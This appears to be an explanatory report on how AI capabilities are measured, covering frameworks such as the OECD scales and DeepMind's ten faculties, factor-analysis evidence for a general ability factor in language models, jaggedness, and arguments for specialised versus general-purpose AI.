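Lists of abilities can also help to define artificial general intelligence. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for it. "Levels of AGI" instead combines strength and breadth in a grid, with a row for each level of strength and columns for narrow and general AI. Its two levels below Competent are "Emerging", for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and "No AI". In the original 2023 version, the narrow column had examples at every level, but the general column stopped at Emerging, where Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, four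 levels below AlphaFold in the narrow column.

The grid does not show which abilities a general system lacks, and its highest level is difficult to apply. The OECD objects that this level, Superhuman AGI, which requires a system to outperform everyone at every task, is too abstract to measure in practice.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests AI systems on ten abilities based on the CHC taxonomy: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

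Equal weights still involve a choice about what matters. Long-term memory counts for 20% because it appears twice, as storage and as retrieval, while mathematics counts for 10%. If Hendrycks and colleagues had merged the two memory abilities, every other ability would have counted for slightly more, and the same models would have received different totals.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, criticise earlier schemes for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. They worked at Google DeepMind, and they propose ten "faculties". Eight are basic:

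- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the senses.
- **Generation:** producing outputs, such as speech, text, movements and computer commands.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing information and retrieving it later.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
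- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks.

The other two are composite because they require several basic faculties at once. Problem solving means finding solutions in a particular domain, and social cognition means interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

These categories group capabilities differently from the functions of prediction, generation, manipulation and coordination. Generation includes a robot arm's movements as well as essays and computer code. Persuasion and cooperation both fall under social cognition, and prediction has no separate category.

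The proposed protocol has three stages. In the first, evaluators test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write its own answers.

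In the second stage, people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. This baseline is lower than the one in "Levels of AGI", which compares systems with skilled adults. A system could therefore beat half the sample at legal reasoning but still be far worse at it than a lawyer.

Finally, evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want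 further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

Being above the median on everything is a more demanding standard than it sounds. If the ten faculties were independent, a person would have a one-in-two chance of being above the median on each, and only about one person in 1,024 would manage all ten:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share would be larger, but it would still be well under half. A system could therefore fail the standard and still have a better profile than most adults.

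Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles with hypothetical systems. They say that existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics to fill them. They also recommend testing whole systems, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and users never use the model by itself. But tools can change what a test measures. For example, if a system looks up the date of a battle online, a memory test would measure its ability to search instead.

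### How the scoring rule can change the verdict

A profile of ten results still leaves open how to decide whether a system has reached human level. Suppose that an invented system outperforms these percentages of the human sample:

| Faculty | Percentage of people outperformed |
|---|---|
| Perception | 70 |
| Generation | 95 |
| Attention | 60 |
| Learning | 20 |
| Memory | 90 |
| Reasoning | 85 |
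| Metacognition | 35 |
| Executive functions | 55 |
| Problem solving | 88 |
| Social cognition | 72 |

Judged by its average of 67% across the ten faculties, the system is well above the median person. Judged by its lowest score, 20% for learning, it is well below human level. It beats the median on eight of the ten faculties, so it passes if the standard is "most" but fails if it is "all".

The choice of rule also affects which improvements raise the score most. If the developer raises learning from 20 to 40, the average rises only from 67 to 69 and the count stays at eight, but the minimum rises from 20 to 35, because metacognition is now the weakest faculty. A developer who wanted to raise the average could equally well improve something the system already does well.

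Real scores show the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues use an average, and by their calculation GPT-5 scores more than twice as high as GPT-4. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so taking the lowest score instead would show no progress between them. The two rules give the same result only at 100%, which requires full marks on every ability because none can contribute more than 10%.

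The best rule depends on the purpose. An average is reasonable for tracking overall progress over time. A minimum is more suitable for deciding whether a system could take over a job that needs all the abilities, since excellent reasoning does not make up for forgetting every instruction overnight. The OECD's suggestion for AGI, level 5 on every scale, is a minimum rule, and so is a requirement to beat the median on all ten faculties.

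Scores also need comparable units before they can be averaged. Hernández-Orallo warns that 90% on a picture-recognition test cannot be averaged with 72% on a language test or 570 points in Pac-Man. Converting each score to a human percentile helps, but percentiles depend on how much people differ. If nearly everyone scores between 95 and 97 out of 100 on a memory test, two extra marks could move a system from the bottom of the human range to the top.

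### From abilities to occupations

Jobs need different abilities at different levels, so the OECD (2026) has built an exposure measure that compares AI's abilities with those each occupation requires. The measure maps the nine domains to occupations and uses an AI Capability Gap index. A lower gap means AI is closer to having the abilities an occupation needs, so the occupation is potentially more exposed.

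The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* outlined in 2025 how such a mapping could work. Experts on a sample of jobs would judge the level each job requires in each domain, and AI-based techniques and statistical inference would extend their judgements to other occupations. For example, adapting lessons to pupils' varying needs requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. In November 2024, AI was rated lower in all three domains, at levels 3, 2 and 2.

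Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports results for about 900 occupations. Office and administrative support had the smallest gap, at 0.8, with billing clerks and data entry keyers at or near zero. Production followed at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. Legal occupations and education were at 5.8, and community and social service had the largest gap, at 6.4. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD stresses that the index measures potential exposure and does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' decisions.

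The low figure for food preparation shows the weakness of a combined gap. The OECD's level 2 for manipulation describes robots that work in controlled environments without time limits, conditions unlike those in a restaurant kitchen at lunchtime. A job may have a small combined gap because AI meets most of its requirements, but a robot that cannot handle the food still cannot do the job, so the largest single shortfall may also be more informative than the combined gap here.

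The index also carries over the problem that different systems lead different domains. An occupation that needs level 3 in both language and vision has no gap in either, even if one system reaches that level in language and another in vision. An employer would then have to combine the two, or wait for a single system that does both. A small gap is therefore compatible with either specialised systems or general-purpose models dominating.

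The measure may also be out of date. Unless the OECD used newer ratings that it has not published, "current" AI means AI from November 2024. The age of the ratings matters because the results are sensitive to small changes in them. Wealth Professional reports that an advance of one level in AI's cognitive abilities would extend exposure well beyond clerical work, into computing, business and finance, and parts of management.

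### The objection to a human yardstick

Critics object that human abilities are the wrong measure for machines. Hernández-Orallo gives six reasons not to use human tests on AI. The most basic is that a test is designed for a particular population. A vocabulary test can indicate general intelligence in people because of how people learn words, but a language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He also notes that developers can build a system for a test, that people and AI use very different amounts of data and computing power, and that many AI systems are components that have no body and do nothing outside their task.

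The history of AI testing supports him. Researchers built systems that excelled at IQ-type problems, such as completing number series, but could do nothing else. The Winograd Schema Challenge asked questions about pronouns that were meant to require common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, a reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. Several systems did very well without such understanding, by exploiting statistical patterns in the wording.

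One of his reasons has weakened since he published the list in 2021. He observed that when people say AI can do two things, they usually mean that one system does the first and another does the second. A single general-purpose model can now take most written tests, so a profile of one system is more meaningful than it was then. His point about populations still applies. Private questions, as in DeepMind's protocol, prevent a system from memorising the answers, but they do not guarantee that a test of attention measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

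Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their taxonomy as a practical framework and a "starting point", and say that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines. They also expect AI to develop abilities that do not fit their categories. Some already exist, such as perceiving distances with LiDAR, which uses reflected laser light. But they argue that psychology provides decades of evidence about which abilities matter for intelligent behaviour. They also argue that the faculties describe what a system can accomplish, however it does so, which means an AI could pass a test of memory without remembering things the way people do.

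That defence is good when the question is how close AI is to doing everything people can do, since any answer has to refer to people (even if, as some argue, human intelligence is itself specialised). It is a weaker reason to classify all AI this way. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, plan a day or recognise a face, so it would do badly on nearly all ten faculties, and comparing systems by such profiles would favour general-purpose models from the start. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays would learn more from a test on X-rays, and Burnell and colleagues themselves consider it critical to test a system on the work it will do.

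## Whether the categories are separate abilities in AI models

Hernández-Orallo and Vold treated two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. A stricter test uses models' actual scores. If two categories are separate abilities, some models should be strong in the first and weak in the second, and other models should show the reverse. If every model that writes better code also writes better summaries, "coding" and "summarising" may be two names for one ability.

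Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ranked models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (such as mathematics or coding) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a benchmark's category makes only a small difference to how models rank.

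### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden dimensions, called factors, that could produce the correlations between tests. With one factor, the formula is:

score = loading × general ability + remainder

The score is one model's result on one test, in standard deviations above or below the average of all the models. General ability is a single number for each model, the same on every test. The loading is a number for each test that measures how closely its results follow general ability. The remainder is the part of the score that general ability does not account for, including luck and any skills that only this test requires.

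Suppose a coding test has a loading of 0.9 and a model has a general ability of 2, so the formula predicts a score of 1.8. If the model scores 1.5, the remainder is −0.3. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in coding scores that the factor accounts for, which here is 81%. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so the coding test and a law test with a loading of 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72.

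Researchers know only the scores and must estimate the loadings from them. When one factor cannot reproduce the correlations between tests, they add another, with its own loading for each test. Several of the studies below use principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of test scores capturing the most variation. Item response theory applies a similar idea to single questions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains that it estimates a model's chance of answering correctly from the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and that it can use several abilities instead of one.

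### Early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Comprehension, which covered tasks such as summarising news articles, accounted for 33% of the variation. Language modelling (next-token prediction) accounted for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. The factors were related, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51.

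By that test, these models have separate abilities. GPT-NeoX had the highest score for language modelling but was below average at comprehension and reasoning. The larger of two Cohere Command models was the best at comprehension but below average at language modelling. Part of the reason is instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions). The eight instruction-tuned models among the 29 tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This fits the earlier point that, after pretraining, a model that is better at generation isn't necessarily better at prediction.

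The evidence is weak, though. Burnell, Hao and colleagues' factor model scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. They attributed the poor fit to the small sample, and a second statistical method gave similar factors. The separation of language modelling from the other abilities also depended on mixing instruction-tuned models with untuned ones, so a sample of today's chatbots might not show it.

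*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one general factor instead. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor accounted for about 66% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer adds that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "achievement", because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

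*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) found that three components captured about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores. The largest was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the smallest mainly reflected programming. Within each model family, each component rose by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in training compute.

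Three correlated factors can sit beneath a general factor, as the broad abilities do in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to the lack of a sufficiently varied set of tests, which psychologists took decades to develop for people.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took its scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a public leaderboard of open models, and Krakauer used major releases from six developers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed safety benchmarks and got a very different result.

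| Study | Models | Tests | Variation on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variation that tests share) |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 | 47% |

The percentages come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The safety result shows that these methods don't always find a general factor. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises them for refusing harmless ones. Another factor, based partly on a test of truthfulness, was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused. Refusing is mostly a tendency rather than an ability, and developers can choose how strict to make a model. A general factor in models' capabilities therefore doesn't imply that there is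 one in their behaviour.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the largest component captured only about half the variation in a more varied set of benchmarks. The next component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it did relatively well on long computer tasks and relatively badly on some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on coding and computer tasks, so the component seems to result from the company's priorities.

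None of these studies reproduces the earlier lists of categories, including the ten faculties and the four functions. They find dimensions such as reasoning, comprehension and carrying out long computer tasks. This doesn't show that the other categories are wrong, because few of the benchmarks test coordination between people, and none required the language models to handle physical objects.

### How model size can create a general factor

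A general factor can appear even when the underlying skills have nothing to do with each other. It is enough for larger models to be better at everything. Take eight invented models:

| Model | Size | Translation score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 20 | 20 |
| B | Small | 20 | 30 |
| C | Small | 30 | 20 |
| D | Small | 30 | 30 |
| E | Large | 70 | 70 |
| F | Large | 70 | 80 |
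| G | Large | 80 | 70 |
| H | Large | 80 | 80 |

The correlation between translation and arithmetic scores is exactly zero among the small models and exactly zero among the large ones. Across all eight models it is 0.96, and one component captures 98% of the variation. This is only because the developers of the large models spent more on both abilities, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that translation and arithmetic were one ability.

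Kearns controlled for model size across 19 sets of questions, from spotting sarcasm to following a series of swaps, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer controlled for release date instead, since newer models are generally better, and the share of variation explained by the largest component fell from 90% to 77%. Size and date therefore explain part of the general factor, but much of it remained in both studies.

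Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. The results only partly support this. Kearns first used a standard analysis, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability, and found a factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. An alternative analysis included model size and replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve, since scores cannot fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. The dominant factor then split into two large factors (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%). But when Kearns used the curve without including size, the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so it seems to result mostly from the change of curve. Parameter count is also only one measure of a developer's investment, because a small recent model may have had more and better training than a large old one.

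Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers build models specialised for reasoning. The largest component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer says the change cannot be confirmed statistically.

He also finds that most tests correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath that factor. But the negative correlations come partly from the arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing their common component leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model, so if one is high, others must be low. The average correlation would be close to −0.25 whether or not the models were specialised. The individual pairs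 are more informative. For instance, difficult mathematics and science questions still correlated positively, as did school arithmetic and coding.

### Which models and tests are in the sample

Factor analysis describes differences within a sample, so its results depend on the sample. According to Krakauer, the largest component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, well below his 90% for models. This doesn't mean that AI is more general than people, because his sample runs from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the much stronger o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. If psychologists tested six-year-olds and adults together, they would also find a larger general factor, because the adults would do better on nearly everything.

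Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations. Benchmarks with results from many years of models tend to correlate strongly, since a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. A benchmark with results only from recent models can correlate more weakly with the others.

AI models are also not independent of one another in the way that people in a psychological study usually are. The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, so many of the models were closely related. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) notes that models' capabilities may form clusters instead of the bell curve that standard methods often assume. It adds that human tests often have far more test-takers than questions, whereas its own dataset has more questions (13,232) than models (4,272).

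Shared training data is another possible cause of correlation. Most language models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, and a developer who collects more of this data will probably add material on law, medicine and programming at the same time. Scores in all three would then rise together, even if learning law did not improve programming.

Contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training, can distort the results in either direction. If newer models have seen the answers to many benchmarks, their scores rise on all of them and the general factor looks stronger, whereas a model that has seen only one benchmark appears to have a special talent. Random error weakens correlations, which makes abilities look more separate than they are. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise and that nobody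 has established how much.

The most important omission from these studies is purpose-built models. Nearly all the models tested are language models, because systems such as AlphaFold and chess programs cannot take tests like a law exam. A sample that included many such systems would have a much weaker general factor. The studies show that capabilities tend to rise together among general-purpose models, but not that an AI system must be good at everything to be good at one thing.

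### Shared ability or separate work

Even a perfect measurement of the general factor would not reveal its cause. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

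One argument for the deep case is that language models share a training objective. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that learning to predict internet text affects performance so strongly that a single ability may be enough to describe the models. Epoch AI adds that early language models, trained on relatively unselected text, overtook specialised models on many language tasks, with no need for separate models for translation and summarisation.

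The Claude component is some evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's investment in computer tasks did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if general training were enough. But such data might also improve other skills, so the spending is not conclusive evidence.

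If the deep explanation is right, a company that specialises in tax advice has to compete with every general improvement in large models. If the contingent explanation is right, general-purpose developers must work on tax separately, and a specialist that does this work better can stay ahead. To find out which is right, researchers need to train a model on one task and measure how its performance on others changes, because correlations between abilities across finished models could come from either transfer or parallel investment.

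### Jaggedness

The general factor is hard to reconcile with many people's experience of AI doing something impressive and then failing at something easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one. A change in wording or formatting alone can make a model fail where it had succeeded.

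The best-known early evidence is a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two a "jagged technological frontier". The models in that experiment are long out of date, but newer models are still uneven. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

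Researchers have begun to study the causes of jaggedness in artificial tasks, where they know exactly what a network has to calculate. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), a network saw a series of boards of numbers and had to predict a feature of the next board. To do this properly, it had to add up numbers on the current board and combine one of the sums with information from earlier boards. The network learned to do the addition unevenly, which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions. A model can therefore learn a skill unreliably but still well enough to do the larger task most of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much of the jaggedness in commercial models has the same cause.

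Jaggedness can also appear within a subject. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) tests models on generating scientific ideas. It compares general creativity with scientific creativity, and scientific fields with each other. A single "creativity" score would hide both kinds of difference.

### How a general factor and jaggedness can both exist

A general factor concerns differences between models, whereas jaggedness concerns differences between tasks for one model. Suppose that people score about 60 on both of two quizzes, and three invented models get these results:

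| Model | History quiz | Map-reading quiz |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 20 |
| C | 90 | 30 |

The correlation between the quizzes is 1, so a single factor explains all the variation. Yet every model is jagged, scoring 60 points higher on some tasks than on others that people find equally hard. Factor analysis doesn't show this gap because it compares each score with the average for that quiz. Model C, for example, is well above average at reading maps, but only because the other models read them badly.

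Including people in the sample can reveal separate abilities that are hidden when models are compared only with each other. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have done the reverse. A single scale of ability therefore cannot rank the two groups correctly on both kinds of test.

The remainder in the formula also allows for jaggedness. If a general factor accounts for 75% of the variation in every test, each loading is about 0.87 and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5. Assuming that the remainders are independent and follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average in general ability has only about a 4% chance of scoring below average on any given test, but about a one in three chance of doing so on at least one of ten tests. A buyer who chose the model for its overall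 rank could therefore be using it for a task on which it is worse than the average competitor.

Finally, a benchmark score is an average over many questions. Two models can both get 80% on a medical exam, one by failing every question about children and the other by making occasional mistakes in every subject. The first would be a poor choice for a children's hospital, but both would have the same score in a factor analysis of exam results.

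### Predicting success from what a task demands

A different approach starts from the tasks instead of the correlations between models. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, created 18 scales for scoring how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning and of different kinds of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these scales to select smaller sets of benchmark questions, and reports that GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on every scale.

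A question asking for the capital of a little-known country might get 4 for knowledge and 0 for logical reasoning, and a puzzle about dinner seating might get the reverse. Researchers then measure how often a model succeeds as each demand rises, which gives a profile of its abilities. A separate program, called an assessor, uses the ratings of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. If a model usually fails when reasoning demands reach 4, the assessor should predict that it will fail the dinner puzzle, even if the assessor was not trained on any puzzles about dinner.

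Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They report that the profiles explain much of the difference in performance, and that the method can predict results on new questions, including some from outside the distribution used to build the predictor. Predicting new results is a harder test than explaining existing scores, and more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model with unfamiliar work.

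Another advantage of the ratings over factors is that they don't depend on which models are in the sample. If a leaderboard adds a thousand small models, the general factor may grow, but the dinner puzzle still gets 4 for reasoning. The method can also detect jaggedness that overall scores hide, but it will miss failures caused by something nobody rated, such as an unusual question layout.

Accurate predictions would not prove that the 18 scales measure separate abilities in a model. If knowledge and reasoning always improved together, a question's ratings could still predict success, because weaker models would still fail the harder questions. Stronger evidence would be two models with opposite profiles, each succeeding on questions that require its strengths and failing on those that require the other's.

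## The arguments in principle for specialists and for generalists

Training a model on one task can help or harm its performance on another, and much of the dispute over specialised and general-purpose AI is about which effect is larger. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, expect harm whenever tasks have little in common, and they argue in detail for specialisation. Supporters of general-purpose models reply that real tasks have enough in common for a model to learn many of them together. Both sides use mathematics and experiments with different mixtures of training data to support their arguments.

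### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence seems general only because people cannot perceive their own blind spots. Evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program than walking. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good only by human standards, since computers play far better.

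Even if this argument is right, it gives little support to specialised AI in the usual sense. A model that could do every job people do would still be "specialised" by this standard, because those jobs are a tiny part of all conceivable tasks, but its customers would call it general-purpose. The argument is a better reason to avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" than to avoid building models that do many things.

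The next argument is that a system dividing a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But developers need only a finite number of tasks. Whether one model can then learn them with less computing than separate models depends on how much the tasks overlap. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of computing to learn. If they have nothing in common, one model needs 100 units to learn them all, the same as ten separate models. If 8 of the 10 units go on knowledge that every task uses, such as grammar, one model learns that knowledge once and needs only 8 + (10 × 2) = 28 units.

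Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point about planning. Finding a series of actions that achieves a goal can take impossibly long in the worst cases, but an agent that works in only one kind of environment can avoid many of those cases. A route planner for lorries, for example, can assume that lorries stay on roads.

Advocates of specialised systems also appeal to natural selection. Changes that help an organism in one niche often make it less suited to others, so selection tends to favour a close fit to local conditions. They expect competition between AI systems to work the same way. This argument depends on the earlier ones, because competition would favour a general-purpose model if it did a niche task better and more cheaply than anything else.

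For medicine and scientific discovery, Goldfeder and colleagues would build the strongest possible specialists and combine them where necessary. They do not think generality is bad, and they allow that one system might match specialists at folding both proteins and laundry if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by using different parts of its network for different tasks. This exception makes their claim harder to test, because they could credit any success of a large general-purpose model to specialised parts inside it, even though a customer would still be using one general-purpose model.

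### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) as the goal of AI research. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure SAI by how quickly it acquires new skills, because no list of tests could cover the effectively unlimited number of possible skills. They leave open what counts as useful, but mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria.

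To reach SAI, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which simulate what will happen next so that a system can plan. Language models also learn by self-supervision in pretraining. The difference is that Goldfeder and colleagues want models to predict a compact description of a situation, not every word or pixel. They argue that errors accumulate when a model generates one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that *n* tokens are all correct is:

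P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token text has a 37% chance of containing no errors. The formula doesn't account for models correcting mistakes later in the text, so it probably overstates the problem.

SAI is more compatible with general-purpose models than one would expect from the case for specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues say that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, and a broadly trained model is an obvious source of it. Specialists might then be adapted from such models instead of being purpose-built.

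Speed of learning can also mislead, because the model that learns fastest is not always the best in the end. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model for a single language from scratch with fine-tuning a general multilingual model for that language. Fine-tuning gave better results at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. These models had two billion parameters, and Longpre and colleagues note that the crossover also depends on how the general model was trained.

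### The No Free Lunch theorem

For the claim that no algorithm is best at everything, Goldfeder and colleagues cite a theorem that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns algorithms that search for a good option by trying one option after another. For any two such algorithms, a₁ and a₂:

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, which assigns a value to every option. The number of options tried is m, and d is any particular sequence of m values that an algorithm might find. Σ adds up the probabilities over every possible problem. The theorem assumes finite numbers of options and values, and it does not count repeated tries of the same option. Across all possible problems, all algorithms find a given sequence of values equally often, so they have the same average performance, however one scores the values they find.

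A small example shows why. A prospector has three plots of land in a row and can dig in two of them. Each plot contains gold (1) or doesn't (0), so there are eight possible problems. Two algorithms start with plot 1. The "cluster" algorithm treats gold as a sign of more gold nearby, so it digs in plot 2 if plot 1 has gold and in plot 3 if it doesn't. The "scatter" algorithm does the opposite.

| Plots 1, 2, 3 | Cluster finds | Scatter finds |
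|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each algorithm finds each of the four sequences (0, 0; 0, 1; 1, 0; and 1, 1) in exactly two problems. Each therefore finds gold eight times, an average of once per problem. Cluster does better on two problems and scatter on two others. An algorithm that always dug in plots 1 and 2, whatever it found, would also find gold once per problem on average.

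Wolpert had already proved a similar result for machine learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that when every possible way of sorting examples into two classes is equally likely, any learner's average accuracy on unseen examples is 50%, because the labels it has seen give no information about the others.

### Whether the theorem favours specialists

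The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, but real problems are not all equally likely. Suppose gold always occurs in unbroken veins, so the pattern 1, 0, 1 never happens, and the other seven patterns are equally likely. Cluster still finds gold once per problem on average, but scatter's average falls to 6/7, or about 0.86. Cluster is now better overall, even though nobody designed it for any particular piece of land.

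Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorems are not an argument for treating all problems as equally likely. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. But he and Macready also warn that structure in the problems does not by itself justify any particular algorithm. For example, if the pattern 1, 1, 0 were the one that never happened, scatter would have the higher average. Supporters of general-purpose models therefore have to show that many domains share the same kind of structure, and that their models fit it.

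Goldblum and colleagues try to show both. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can print "01" five hundred times, but a record of a thousand coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as itself. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. But Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of real image collections, and of most of the tables they tried, to well below the size that random labels would need.

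Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether networks have a general bias towards simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no visual structure, but they could still prove that the networks would perform well on new cases. GPT-3, an early large language model, also gave much higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers than to complex ones. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, gave higher probabilities to simple sequences.

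Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this kind. He wrote that preferring short programs is itself an assumption about which problems are likely, so its success is consistent with the theorem. He is correct, but this doesn't help the case for specialisation, because if the assumption holds in most domains that people care about, one learning method can do well in all of those domains.

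However, a developer could use the same learning method and network design to train a hundred purpose-built models, each on a different kind of data. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are good evidence for general-purpose methods, but weaker evidence for general-purpose models.

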